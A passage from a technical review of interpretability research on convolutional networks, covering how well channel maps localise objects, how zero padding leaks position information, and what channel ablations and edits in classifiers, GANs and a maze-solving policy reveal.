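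The result is less impressive because the object in a photograph is usually near the middle, so a box there is often right. *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right* (2020) therefore compared the heatmaps with a blob at the centre of every photograph. It supplied the correct category, so that only the location counted, and used the best threshold for each method. On ImageNet, the box from class activation mapping was acceptable in 63.5% of photographs, compared with 52.5% for the box from the central blob.

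A longer follow-up, *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2020), used an improved box score for ImageNet. For photographs of birds and for OpenImages, a more varied collection, it measured how well the heatmap separated the object's pixels from the background. The last row shows a small model that had learned directly from 5 to 25 photographs per category with the object's location marked:

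| | ImageNet | Birds | OpenImages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blob at the centre | 48.9 | 55.9 | 46.7 |
| Class activation mapping | 62.4 | 70.8 | 60.5 |
| Model trained on marked objects | 65.6 | 85.0 | 66.4 |

The heatmaps beat the blob by about 14 points in each collection, so they contain information about where things are. But the blob gets most of the raw score without using the photograph at all. None of the five later methods tested on all three collections did better on average than class activation mapping, although their original papers reported improvements.

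A heatmap can be in the right place and still produce a bad box. *CAM Back Again* (2024) notes that class activation maps tend to mark small, distinctive parts of an object. In a photograph of a duck, for example, the map may be bright only on the face. A box around the face fails the test, even though the map locates the face correctly. These scores therefore probably underestimate how well positions in the network correspond to places in the image.

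In *Weakly Supervised Localization using Deep Feature Maps*, Bency, Kwon and colleagues (2016) used the same correspondence to search for objects. Their program cut out parts of the last layer's grid, stretched each to full size, and computed class scores from it. It then cropped the photograph to the area beneath the part that scored best, and repeated the process on the crop. The method beat earlier ones by up to 8 points of mean average precision, a score that rewards ranking correct results above incorrect ones. This suggests that positions in the last layer still correspond to the pixels beneath them, because otherwise the cropping would often have removed the object.

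### Matching parts between photographs

Boxes test only whether a position lies on the object. Matching the same part in two photographs, such as the left eye of two cats, requires finer information. In *Do Convnets Learn Correspondence?*, Long, Zhang and Darrell (2014) tried this matching with the position vectors of a network much like AlexNet. For each photograph, they found others showing a similar object and matched position vectors between them, keeping neighbouring matches close together. They then used the matches to copy hand-placed marks for parts such as eyes and wheels from one photograph to another.

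A mark counted as correct if its distance from the true position was at most a tenth of the object's longer side. Matching with vectors from the fourth layer placed 24.9% of marks correctly, compared with 24.7% for SIFT, a hand-designed method for describing small image patches, and 19.9% for copying the marks without any matching. With a tolerance of a fortieth, the figures were 4.1%, 3.6% and 2.4%. Doing as well as SIFT was surprisingly good for a layer whose theoretical receptive field was 131 pixels wide, though most of the marks still landed in the wrong place.

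In a second test, the researchers used a simple classifier to identify each marked part from the position vector nearest to the mark. It identified 56% of the parts correctly, compared with 51% for the best version of SIFT. For some parts of a cat's face, the classifier's response often peaked closer to the true location than the 16-pixel spacing would suggest. This was possible because the relative strengths of the channels change as a part moves within a cell.

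The position vectors combine all the channels, so these tests don't show whether individual channel maps keep their place. Siméoni, Avrithis and Chum (2019) tested the maps more directly in *Local Features and Visual Words Emerge in Activations*. Their program finds the peaks in each channel map of the last convolutional layer and pairs peaks in two photographs only if they come from the same channel. It then looks for the one shift and stretch that aligns as many pairs as possible. Two photographs of the same building should produce many pairs that align, while unrelated peaks should align only by chance.

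Siméoni and colleagues used the number of fitting pairs to reorder the results of an image search for Oxford landmarks. For a VGG-16 trained only on ImageNet, mean average precision rose from 44.8% to 51.1%, and on a harder set of searches from 18.4% to 25.3%. For Paris landmarks it rose only from 65.7% to 66.2%. With networks already trained for image search, the gains were smaller, and a few results got slightly worse. They attribute this partly to having only a few hundred or a few thousand channels and partly to channels that respond to the same patterns.

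Matching can't detect a displacement that is the same in both photographs. The 21-pixel kernel described earlier, which copies its input ten pixels to the right, would still produce peaks in matching places. The localisation tests complement matching because they compare the maps with the object's true location.

### Heatmaps over pixels that cannot matter

People also use heatmaps to decide which part of a photograph affected the answer, but a map can be badly wrong about this. In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) built a classifier in which they knew which pixels could not affect the scores. They removed the last pooling layer of VGG-16, leaving a 14×14 grid, and permanently set the weights leading out of the grid's bottom nine rows to zero.

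The receptive-field formulas show which pixels this excludes. In that layer the positions are 16 pixels apart, the first centre is at 7.5, and each field is 196 pixels wide. The fifth row of the grid is the lowest that still affects the scores. Its centre is at 71.5, and its field reaches down to pixel row 169. The 54 pixel rows below that, 24% of the photograph, cannot affect the scores. The network still classified 66.5% of ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with 71.5% without the zeros.

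The researchers then made two sets of 100 pictures, each showing two animals of the same kind, one mostly inside the unused strip. To measure how much of a heatmap fell in the strip, they squared its values there, added them up and took the square root, then divided by the same quantity for the whole picture. An evenly bright heatmap would score 49%. Grad-CAM scored 22.7% on one set and 21.6% on the other. Six other methods scored between 18.5% and 55.8%.

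This refutes the claim that a bright area in a Grad-CAM heatmap must have affected the classification, but not the position hypothesis. The strip contained an animal, and channels that respond to animals were active there, as expected. The error arises because Grad-CAM applies a channel's average gradient everywhere, even at positions where the gradient is zero. Taimeskhanov and colleagues also proved that, in a simpler network with random weights and more than 20 channels, Grad-CAM on average marks any part of the picture that isn't blank, including parts the network ignores.

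HiResCAM, which multiplies each activation by its own gradient, scored zero in the strip, but it also left out pixels that the network could have used. Its heatmap was blank over the bottom 61% of the picture, although only the bottom 24% could not affect the scores. The pixels in between can affect them through positions higher up, whose fields extend downwards. The heatmap omits this influence because HiResCAM draws each position's contribution only over the pixels directly beneath that position. How much the omitted pixels contributed depends on the effective field, which the experiment didn't measure.

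Prototype networks have the same difficulty. A prototype network compares each position vector with vectors learned from training photographs, and explains its answer by showing the best-matching patch beside the training patch. Hoffmann and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, showed that small disturbances such as compression artefacts can change these matches in ways that make no sense to a person. Sacha and colleagues (2024) described a related problem, spatial misalignment, in which the similarity depends on pixels outside the displayed patch. Both criticisms apply to the explanation, which treats a position as if it were cut out of the photograph. A position can depend mainly on its patch and still be changed by the pixels around it.

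### Shifting the picture and shuffling the positions

Subsampling breaks exact shift equivariance. With a spacing of 32 pixels, there are 1,024 ways to shift a picture by 0 to 31 pixels in each direction, and the proof covers only the zero shift. But this failure changes how strongly a position responds more than it changes where the response appears. When the white post in the worked example moved by one pixel, the extra response after pooling appeared in the neighbouring cell. The failures that Azulay and Weiss found are therefore a good reason not to compare a channel's exact values at two positions or in two slightly different crops, but they are weak evidence against using a map as a rough guide to location.

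Shuffling experiments test whether the classifier needs the positions at all. In *Analyzing the Dependency of ConvNets on Spatial Information*, Fan and colleagues (2020) scrambled the positions in the later layers of classifiers during both training and testing, and accuracy fell only slightly. A network can therefore learn to classify photographs without information about where its later layers detected patterns. The result is much weaker evidence on whether the maps in an ordinary, unscrambled network are accurate.

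The difference is clearest in a network that ends with global average pooling, where the order of the last layer's positions can't affect the class scores. Even if a channel map perfectly recorded where every dog snout was, shuffling its positions wouldn't change those scores. In an earlier layer, shuffling also disrupts the input to the 3×3 kernels that follow, so a loss of accuracy there would be more informative. Late positions can be useful to a person studying the network even when their order doesn't affect the classification.

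### Covering part of the photograph

A deep position corresponds fairly well, on average, to the same place in the image, but there are exceptions, so it makes sense to check any position that an explanation depends on. To do this, you can choose a neuron, find its centre with the formulas above, and run the photograph through the network three times: unchanged, with the region beneath the position covered, and with everything except that region covered.

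Suppose a snout channel has a value of 8 at some position. If covering the pixels beneath that position lowers the value to 1, and covering everything else leaves it at 7, the value depends mainly on those pixels. But the bright spot on the map is in the wrong place if the value stays at 7 when those pixels are covered and falls to 2 when the rest are. Repeating the test with larger and larger regions also shows how much of the photograph the value depends on.

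A grey square has edges of its own, which may activate a channel that detects edges, so it helps to compare it with a blurred patch and with a square of the same size somewhere else. A channel may also respond to either of two things, such as a dog's left or right eye, so covering one of them may change little. Covering everything except one eye can reveal this, because the channel's value would stay high.

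To test whether a position still matches the same place in the image, you also have to record the value at that position, not the total over the channel map. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), researchers moved a grey square over photographs and recorded the total activation of one fifth-layer channel map. This shows which pixels affect the channel, but the total would be the same even if the map put every response in the wrong place.

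The check matters even more for vision transformers, in which a layer can combine information from patches anywhere in the image. In *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) studied directions found by sparse autoencoders in one such network. A feature they called "Despair" was most active on a patch of background, but attribution traced its activation to spilled pills elsewhere in the picture, and it also required a frowning face. They inspected 100 features per layer by hand and judged about 14% of those in layer 22 to be active away from their causes, compared with very few before layer 9. They also added patches one at a time to a blank image. A feature's activation returned faster when they started with the patches with the highest attribution than when they started with the patches where it was most active. This was slightly true even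 of features that had seemed to be active in the same place as their causes.

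## Do channels also carry information about where?

A position vector often gives a clue to where in the image it came from, even when separated from its row and column. This happens because a convolutional layer computes something slightly different at the border of the image, and later layers spread that difference inwards. The usual reading, in which the channel index identifies the pattern and the position index identifies the place, is therefore incomplete.

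### How zero padding marks the border

Take a 6×6 image in which every pixel is 1, and a 3×3 kernel whose nine weights are all 1. With a stride of 1 and one zero of padding on each side, the output is

```
4 6 6 6 6 4
6 9 9 9 9 6
6 9 9 9 9 6
6 9 9 9 9 6
6 9 9 9 9 6
4 6 6 6 6 4
```

In an image made entirely of ones, a 3×3 window covers nine ones in the interior. At an edge, three of the nine numbers are padding, and at a corner five are, so the output shows where the border is even though the image is uniform. This doesn't contradict shift equivariance, whose proof assumes a grid without borders.

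In a photograph, a 6 could come from a darker patch instead of the border, but a network can avoid this ambiguity by making its own constant image. If a first-layer kernel has weights of zero and a bias of 1, its channel is 1 at every position, whatever the photograph shows. The next layer pads that channel with zeros, so a kernel of ones again gives 9 in the interior, 6 along the sides and 4 at the corners. A kernel can also detect a single side of the image. If its only nonzero weight is −1 at the top centre and its bias is 1, the output is 1 in the top row, where that weight falls on padding, and ReLU(1 − 1) = 0 everywhere else.

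More layers carry the effect further in. Here is the left end of a long row of ones after repeated kernels of ones that are three wide:

```
one layer       2   3   3   3   3
two layers      5   8   9   9   9
three layers   13  22  26  27  27
```

Each layer extends the effect by one position. In deeper layers, strides have spread the positions farther apart in the photograph, so the effect can reach the middle.

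Image generators have the same cue. *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (2024) studies networks that make pictures by gradually removing noise. A noisy pixel is almost never exactly zero, so exact zeros in a patch show that the patch is at the border.

### Predicting coordinates from a frozen network

Islam, Jia and Bruce (2020), in *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?*, tested whether ordinary classifiers contain information about position. They froze a VGG-16 and a ResNet-152 trained on ImageNet, then trained one small convolutional layer to turn the activations into a map that brightens steadily from left to right. Because the target map was the same for every photograph and the small layer had no padding of its own, the layer could succeed only if the activations varied with position. A second version used a bright blob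 in the centre as the target.

The table gives the rank correlation between the predicted and the target maps on new photographs, where 1 is perfect and 0 means no relationship:

| Input to the small layer | Left-to-right map | Central blob |
|---|---|---|
| The photograph itself | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| VGG-16 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| VGG-16 with its padding removed | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| ResNet-152 | 0.93 | 0.94 |

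The scores for the left-to-right map were even higher on completely black images, at 0.75 for VGG-16 and 0.99 for ResNet-152, so the signal doesn't depend on recognising anything. The signal also grew with depth, with scores of 0.10, 0.34, 0.47, 0.61 and 0.66 from the first of VGG-16's five stages to the last. The larger number of channels in later stages may account for some of the increase, but not for the rise from 0.61 to 0.66, because the last two stages have 512 channels each.

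VGG-16 was trained with padding, so removing it may have damaged the network in ways unrelated to position, which makes the drop in score weaker evidence. The reverse experiment avoids this problem. When the small layer took the photograph directly as input, adding one row of zeros around the photograph raised the score from 0.01 to 0.27, and adding two rows raised it to 0.40. Padding therefore supplies information about position.

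A network may carry that information without using it. For semantic segmentation, in which a network labels every pixel, Islam and colleagues trained VGG-16 from scratch with and without padding. The average overlap with the correct regions was 23.1% with padding and 12.3% without. Some of that gap may come from the smaller maps that unpadded layers produce. *Some Modifications to Our End-to-End UAV Planner* (2026) describes a drone planner in which the data for each grid cell were expressed relative to that cell's own direction, so that the network wouldn't need to know where in the image the cell was. Removing this step hardly affected performance, which the paper attributes to zero padding supplying the missing information.

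### Responses that land outside the frame

VGG-16 still scored 0.38 without padding, possibly because even an unpadded image has a border. *On Translation Invariance in CNNs* (Kayhan and van Gemert, 2020) describes another way for a network to use the border. With the usual padding, a 3×3 kernel with a weight of 1 in its bottom right-hand corner and zeros elsewhere copies the image one pixel up and to the left. A bright pixel in the top left-hand corner of the image disappears because it would land outside the output, while one in the bottom right-hand corner survives. If the network then takes the maximum over all positions, it gets 0 in the first case and 1 in the second.

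A network with one 5×5 kernel and global max pooling learned to distinguish perfectly between patches at the top left and the bottom right. To test how far from the border this works, Kayhan and van Gemert put small photographs in opposite corners of a black square and surrounded the square with increasingly wide black margins. A ResNet-18 could still distinguish the two locations with a margin of 128 pixels, which is farther than any pixel in a standard 224×224 image is from the border (at most 112 pixels). A BagNet, whose neurons each depend on only 33×33 pixels, failed when the margin was large, as expected if the information has to come from the border.

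They also tested whether a network would use position when it didn't need to. In every training image, a red block and a green block sat side by side, and the task was to say which was on the left. The images with red on the left had the blocks near the top, and the others had them near the bottom. One set of test images kept this arrangement and the other reversed it:

| Treatment of the border | Same arrangement | Reversed arrangement |
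|---|---|---|
| No padding | 100.0% | 0.2% |
| Zero padding | 99.8% | 8.4% |
| Circular padding | 73.7% | 73.7% |
| Full convolution | 89.7% | 89.7% |

Guessing would give 50%, so with zero padding or no padding, the network had mostly learned to tell top from bottom, even though the order of the colours always gave the right answer. Circular padding fills each side with values from the opposite side, which removes the border but puts the picture's right edge next to its left edge. Full convolution adds enough zeros for every kernel weight to pass over every pixel, so no response falls outside the output.

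Full convolution also helped on photographs, raising a ResNet-50's accuracy from 26.4% to 31.1% with only 50 training images per ImageNet category. With plenty of data the difference largely disappeared, perhaps because the training images showed each kind of object in enough places. But full convolution removes only one of the two sources of position information. It still pads with zeros, so a constant channel still produces lower values at the border.

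### Position after averaging over all positions

Global average pooling discards the order of the positions, but it doesn't remove information about position that is already in the channels.

Suppose s is the evidence for a snout at some position, between 0 and 1, and an earlier layer has used the border to compute a channel t that is 1 in the left half of the frame and 0 in the right half. The next layer can then compute

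$$\text{left snout}=\mathrm{ReLU}(s+t-1)\qquad\qquad\text{right snout}=\mathrm{ReLU}(s-t)$$

These equal s and 0 in the left half, and 0 and s in the right half, so the average of the first map is positive only if there is a snout on the left. Each kernel is the same at every position, as weight sharing requires, but its input now includes the position.

In *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye*, Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021) showed that networks can learn channels that encode location. They placed a small image in one square of a black grid and trained a ResNet-18 to predict its location, with one output channel for each location and global average pooling as the final step. The network reached 100% accuracy on 3×3, 5×5 and 7×7 grids, whether they padded with zeros or with values copied from near the border.

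When they instead shuffled the pooled channels at random before a final linear layer, accuracy fell to 78.8%, 37.8% and 21.4%. A network trained to recognise ten kinds of object in the same images lost much less accuracy, falling from 82.6% to 73.6% on the smallest grid. They conclude that information about position depends on the order of the channels, while information about an object's category largely doesn't.

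The conclusion about position seems right, but the contrast with categories is doubtful. On the smallest grid, which has nine locations, about as many as there are categories, the shuffled network got 78.8% of the locations right, better than its result for categories. The large losses came with 25 and 49 locations. These networks also trained with the shuffling in place. A linear layer whose inputs arrive in random order can use little except their total, so the network probably learned to express the category as an overall level of activation. In an ordinary classifier, where one channel detects fur and another detects wheels, shuffling the channels would probably ruin the classification.

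A follow-up study tested an ordinary network, a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, by freezing it and adding only a 1×1 convolution and global average pooling. Neither step uses the arrangement of the positions, so any information about location had to come from the channels. The location could still be recovered from the channels together.

### Removing the channels that depend on position

To see whether a network relies on such channels, Islam and colleagues studied one trained to label street scenes. They ran each scene and its mirror image through the network and ranked the 2,048 channels by how much their averages changed. They then set the highest-ranked channels to zero. The score is the average overlap with the correct regions:

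| Channels set to zero | Most changed by mirroring | Random |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.0% | 74.0% |
| 100 | 71.9% | 73.4% |
| 500 | 64.7% | 70.5% |

This suggests that the network uses position, but the comparison with random channels isn't quite fair. Channels with large values usually change more, so the ranking may favour strongly active channels, whose removal would do more damage anyway. Mirroring also changes more than position, since a car facing left becomes one facing right. Islam and colleagues tried to correct for this by mirroring the kernels too, and got a similar pattern.

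A comparison between the two sides of the street is more convincing. Using scenes with pedestrians on only one side, the researchers identified "left" channels, which were more active when the pedestrians were on the left, and "right" channels, which were more active when they were on the right. Removing ten "left" channels lowered the score for the left half of the scenes by 0.6 percentage points, compared with 0.08 for ten "right" channels. The gap widened as they removed more channels. Removing "right" channels hurt the score for the right half more than removing "left" channels did. Both lists came from the same procedure, so a general preference for active channels can't easily explain why the damage depended on the side.

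Classification needs information about position less. When Islam and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to produce similar pooled values for shifted copies of an image, its accuracy on 100 categories stayed at 72.6%. The network gave the same answer after a shift 85.6% of the time, up from 70.1%.

### Blind spots

Information about position can also be a nuisance. In *Mind the Pad*, Alsallakh, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020) investigated a traffic-light detector that found a light in one video frame but missed it in the next, although the light had moved only slightly.

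They gave the detector an all-zero image, so any variation in its maps had to come from the network. The first layer's maps were constant. In the second layer, the outermost row or column on each side differed from the rest, because the first layer's biases had made its outputs nonzero while the padding around them was still zero. The differing strips grew thicker from layer to layer, and from about the eighth layer lines began to move inwards.

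One band of lines near the top of the frame raised the score for "background" and lowered the score for "traffic light". A clearly visible light in that band got a score of 7%, and moving the picture up or down made it detectable again. When Alsallakh and colleagues filled the padding with a mirror image of the nearest values instead of zeros, the band disappeared. After retraining, average precision rose from 49.6% to 57.0%, counting a box as correct if it overlapped the true one by at least half.

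The lines differed from side to side partly because a kernel with a stride can cover the padding unevenly. Suppose a 3×3 kernel with a stride of 2 crosses a row of 224 values, numbered from 0 to 223, with one zero at each end. Its first window includes the left-hand zero, but its 112th and last covers values 221 to 223 and misses the right-hand zero. A row of 225 values has room for one more window, which includes the right-hand zero. In ResNets and MobileNets trained on the standard 224×224 images, kernels therefore cover zeros mainly at the top and left, and some become lopsided. Retraining five of these networks on 225×225 images, without adding any picture content, raised accuracy by 0.3 to 0.6 percentage points.

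A blind spot is hard to notice in a channel map. If the map is dark where a traffic light is visible, you might conclude that the channel doesn't detect traffic lights, even though the same light would have activated it a few pixels lower. Running a blank image through the network shows where the blind spots are. However, not every uneven map is a fault. One channel in this detector was active mainly in the top half of the scenes and another mainly on the road, which may just reflect where things appear in street scenes.

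### Stripes in the last layer

Information about layout can also survive pooling without relying on the border, if a channel detects how things are arranged relative to each other. In *Weight Banding* (2021), Petrov, Voss and colleagues found signs of this in the last convolutional layers of InceptionV1, ResNet-50 and VGG-19. They used non-negative matrix factorisation to reduce the many input channels to three groups, and showed each group as a colour. The kernels appeared as horizontal stripes, meaning the weights differed between rows but hardly at all between columns.

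A striped kernel can test whether one thing is above another. If it has positive weights for sky in its top row and for grass in its bottom row, and a bias that cancels either one alone, it responds along the horizon. The average of its responses over all positions still indicates that sky was above grass, but not where.

Petrov and colleagues suggest that networks learn the stripes to preserve layout that pooling would otherwise destroy. When they trained on photographs rotated by 90 degrees, the stripes rotated too, so they come from the data rather than a bug. When they removed the final pooling from InceptionV1 and ResNet-50, so that the classifier could read every position separately, the stripes disappeared. The stripes never appeared in AlexNet, which has no such pooling.

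VGG-19 is an exception because its stripes remained after the pooling was removed. The researchers also tested a simplified network that averaged only along each row, which kept the vertical positions. To their surprise, the stripes disappeared from the last layer but appeared in the one before it. The hypothesis is plausible, but they did not remove the stripes from a trained network to see which classifications depended on them. Fan and colleagues found that classifiers can do almost as well with scrambled positions, which suggests that the benefit may be small.

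### Finding the object

*Deep CNNs and the Ventral Visual Stream* (Yamins, 2025) presents results from a 2016 study in which Hong, Yamins, Majaj and DiCarlo recorded from two areas of the macaque visual cortex, V4 and the higher inferior temporal cortex (IT), and trained simple decoders to estimate an object's position from the responses. For objects against complex backgrounds, IT gave better estimates than V4 or a model of V1, the first visual area of the cortex. These results point against a view that was common in neuroscience, that the visual system gives up information about position as it becomes better at recognising objects.

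A convolutional network behaved similarly, even though it was trained only to name categories. Decoders could estimate the object's horizontal position better from each successive layer, and their estimates also improved as the network's training went on.

The backgrounds help to explain this. On simple striped patches against plain grey, the model of V1 did better than either V4 or IT. An early layer records precisely where every edge is, but on a busy background a simple decoder can't pick out the object's edges. Once later layers have separated an aeroplane from the clouds behind it, the aeroplane's position is easier to read.

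Later work supports the link with recognition. *Hierarchical optimization predicts plasticity in the macaque inferior temporal cortex* reports that decoders recovered an object's vertical position 20.5% better from the inferior temporal cortex of monkeys trained on objects. In *The spatiotemporal neural dynamics of object location representations in the human brain*, location information emerged in networks trained on categories much as it did in people.

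These results don't show that single channels encode position. A decoder that reads a whole layer can use which positions are active as well as which channels. If an aeroplane channel is active on the left of its map, the decoder can infer that the aeroplane is on the left, which is consistent with the usual reading. These decoders also recovered the location of an object, whereas Islam and colleagues recovered the coordinates of every position, even in a black image. The work on brains and deeper layers therefore shows that recognition doesn't require discarding position, and the pooling experiments show that some of that information is in the channels.

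### One pattern in one part of the frame

A channel can therefore mean "a pedestrian on the left" rather than "a pedestrian". It still applies the same test everywhere, but the test includes evidence about the border, so the channel index carries some of the information usually attributed to the position index.

It is less clear how many channels are like this. *Padding Aware Neurons* (2023) estimates that at least 1.5% to 3% of the kernels in deep convolutional networks specialise in locating the padding. Later channels can combine the output of these kernels with other patterns, so the number of channels affected could be much larger. In ImageNet classifiers, the padding signal served mostly as evidence against particular kinds of animal and rarely for them. One explanation the paper offers is that photographs of animals tend to be well framed, which keeps the animal's distinctive features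 away from the border.

The usual ways of naming channels can easily miss information about position. Network Dissection's score ignores where in the frame a concept appears, so a channel for dogs on the left and a channel for dogs on the right could both get the name "dog". Some of the 91 dog channels in the last convolutional layer of that VGG network might differ in this way and not by breed or body part. Moving one cut-out dog from left to right across a plain background and recording each channel's highest value would show whether they do. The value should vary only slightly, because of the stride, for a channel that detects dogs anywhere, and should fall as the dog crosses the middle for a channel that detects dogs on the left.

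## Does changing a channel at a chosen position change behaviour as the picture predicts?

A channel can match a pattern perfectly without affecting the network's output. Suppose two channels are both active on snow, but later layers give one of them a weight of zero. Their maps, the photographs that activate them most and their Network Dissection scores could all be identical, so you can't tell from these which channel the network uses. To find out, you have to change each channel and see what happens to the output.

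An edit replaces one number in the activation tensor, A[i,j,k], with a chosen value v, and the remaining layers run as usual. If channel k detects a pattern and position (i, j) stands for a place, setting the number to zero should have the same effect as removing the pattern from that place, and setting it to a high value should have the same effect as adding the pattern there.

Researchers can use a classifier to test only the claim about channels, because it outputs one score per category for the whole photograph. To test the claim about positions, they need a network whose output also involves locations, such as an image generator or a program that moves around a board.

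### Removing channels from a classifier

Bau and colleagues removed channels from the last convolutional layer of their VGG-16 scene classifier by setting whole maps to zero, without retraining the network. For each scene category, they measured how well the network could still distinguish that category from all the others. They ranked the 512 channels by how much damage each one did when removed alone, using the training photographs, and then tested groups of channels on new ones. These are the results for "ski resort":

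| Channels removed | Ski resorts against other scenes | All 365 categories |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Guessing would give 50% in the first column and 0.27% in the second. Removing the four most important channels lowered the ski-resort figure to 64.0%. According to their Network Dissection labels, those four detect snow, mountains, houses and trees. The pattern was similar for other categories. Removing the 20 most important channels for a category reduced average accuracy to 53.0%, while removing the other 492 lowered accuracy by an average of only 3.6 percentage points.

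The labels played no part in choosing the four channels, so the labels' fit with a ski resort is meaningful, but four labels could fit by luck. Across the whole layer, channels that were among the four most important for many categories also tended to match a named concept more closely, which is better evidence.

The same study shows that later layers can respond as if a pattern were present when it isn't. Bau and colleagues altered a photograph of a ski resort imperceptibly so that the network classified it as a bedroom. The channels for snow, mountains, houses and trees became less active, and channels for beds, heads and sofas became active where the photograph showed no such objects. These channels affected the classification as expected from their names, but they no longer detected those objects reliably.

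### Why another study found the opposite

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, found that channels with a strong preference for one category were no more important than the rest. They set one channel map at a time to zero and measured how much worse the network did on all the test images together. They compared this drop in performance with the channel's selectivity, measured by the score based on average activations, which was 0.82 for the imaginary car channel.

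In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, removing selective channels did no more damage than removing unselective ones. In an 11-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories, more selective channels tended to be less important (rank correlation −0.428). Most of that correlation came from the early layers, and there was none in later layers. Morcos and colleagues warned that studying highly selective units, or making images that excite them, may be misleading.

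Removing a channel can greatly reduce accuracy for a few categories and still have little effect on overall accuracy. Suppose a network has 1,000 equally common categories. If removing channel A lowers accuracy by 20 percentage points for five categories and leaves the rest unchanged, overall accuracy falls by 0.1 points. It falls by the same amount if removing channel B lowers accuracy by 0.1 points for every category, so overall accuracy alone cannot distinguish a specialised channel from one that helps every category slightly. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) found that removing one channel rarely caused a large drop in overall accuracy but did cause a significant loss for some categories.

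The two studies also measured different kinds of specialisation. A perfect snow detector would have only a weak preference for any one scene category, and Morcos and colleagues acknowledged that they had measured selectivity for categories, not features. Their result is a good reason not to judge a channel's importance by its preference for a category, but it provides little evidence about whether snow detectors matter.

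Removing channels one at a time can also underestimate their importance when several do the same job, as the aircraft features may have done. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) suggests that relying on single removals could explain why studies of selectivity disagree. It also points out that removal shows only what a trained network uses, not what it needed in order to learn.

Leavitt and Morcos tested whether networks need selectivity for categories by penalising it during training. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) reports that networks did not need this selectivity and that it sometimes made them worse. It may still help early in training, since *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) found that it matters during the first passes through the data. These results don't rule out channels that detect parts or materials, which many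 categories can share.

The choice of replacement value also matters. Morcos and colleagues found that setting maps to their average values did more damage than setting them to zero, even though the average seems more typical. One plausible explanation is that most detectors are inactive at most positions, so using the average everywhere affects later layers as if the pattern were faintly present all over the image. Zero is a normal value for a channel after a ReLU.

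A more recent experiment takes location into account, although it still removes whole channels. *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers* (2026) turned each channel's activations back into a picture and measured how much of the picture's energy fell on the tail of one Birman cat. With 70% of the channels removed, the predicted probability was 0.61 if the channels most concentrated on the tail were removed first, 0.83 if the order was random, and 0.88 if the tail channels were removed last. The location of the energy in a channel's picture therefore helps predict how much the channel matters. But the probability stayed above one half even when the tail channels were removed first, so the network had plenty of other evidence for the cat.

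### Adding a door to a church

In an image generator, researchers can edit one position and look for the result in the same part of the picture. A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains a generator, which turns random numbers into a picture, against a second network, which learns to distinguish the generator's pictures from real photographs. The generator computes its channel maps before there is a picture in which to detect anything, so a "tree" channel can only help to draw a tree or become active alongside the channels that do.

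Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *GAN Dissection*, edited generators trained on photographs of churches, conference rooms and other scenes. They used a set of channels U at a set of positions P. To remove a pattern, they set those activations to zero. To insert it, they set each channel to its average value where the pattern normally appears. If x_i is the picture after insertion and x_a the picture after removal, the average causal effect on an object type c is

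$$\delta_{U\to c}=\mathbb{E}[s_c(x_i)]-\mathbb{E}[s_c(x_a)]$$

Here s_c marks the pixels that a separate segmentation model labels as c, and the averages run over many pictures and positions. If doors fill 6% of the tested area after insertion and 1% after removal, the effect is 5 percentage points. (The paper also rescales the effect so that rare and common objects are comparable.)

Objects usually depend on several channels, and there are more than 10³⁵ ways to choose 20 channels from 512, too many to test individually. The researchers therefore gave each channel an adjustable strength between 0 and 1, used gradients to find the strengths with the largest effect, and kept the top 20 channels. Some effect is expected, since they selected the channels for it, but they did not select for how that effect would depend on the surroundings.

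Activating the 20 door channels at a single position in the fourth layer of the church generator often produced a door there if the position was on a building. The door's size, angle and style suited the wall. The edit worked especially well where there was already a window. The same 20 values could not produce a door in the sky or on a tree. Where there was already a door, the edit sometimes just made it larger.

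The door appears where the researchers tried to put it, which supports the position hypothesis. The claim about channels needs a condition, because the door channels produce a door only if other channels allow it. A later layer can impose such a condition by computing ReLU(d + b − 1), where d is the strength of the door channels and b is the evidence for a building. The result is 1 when both are 1 and 0 when either is 0.

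The researchers looked for where the unsuccessful doors were lost by measuring how much each edit changed the later layers. The changes grew until the twelfth layer, but they stayed smaller for edits that produced no visible door. By the fourteenth layer, edits near buildings had a much larger effect than edits near trees or sky. This shows that later layers gradually suppress a misplaced door, but the researchers could not explain how.

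How well an object can be removed also depends on the scene. The 2020 study by Bau and colleagues took a generator of church pictures and removed the 20 channels that best matched trees. The area covered by trees fell by 53.3% over 10,000 pictures. The buildings stayed, and the generator filled in walls and windows that the trees had hidden. In conference rooms, removing 20 channels erased most of the people, curtains or windows, but tables and chairs only became smaller or sparser. Windows were hard to remove from bedrooms. Bau and colleagues suggest that, for the generator, some objects are optional and others help define the scene.

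They also found 20 channels that seemed to cause visible flaws by looking at the pictures in which each channel was most active. Removing these channels improved a standard measure of realism from 43.16 to 27.14, where lower is better. Removing 20 random channels left it at 43.17, so the improvement came from those particular channels and not from removing channels in general.

### Redirecting a maze solver with one number

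A generator's layers produce a door in a picture directly, so a harder test is whether an edit can change a sequence of decisions. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied a convolutional network that sees a picture of a maze and chooses which way to move. Another group had used reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) to train it to reach a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese was always in the 5×5 squares at the top right. When the researchers put the cheese elsewhere, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top right anyway.

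A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16×16 map. Mini and colleagues looked through the maps and found 11 channels whose positive values moved with the cheese.

They first tested these channels by replacing their values with values from a different maze. If the channels carry only the cheese's location, the replacement should have no effect when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes. They tested this on 200 mazes, at the square where the routes to the cheese and to the top right divide. The replacement changed the most likely move there in 40% of cases when the values came from a maze with the cheese elsewhere, and in 11% when the cheese was in the same place. So the channels carry mainly, but not only, the cheese's location.

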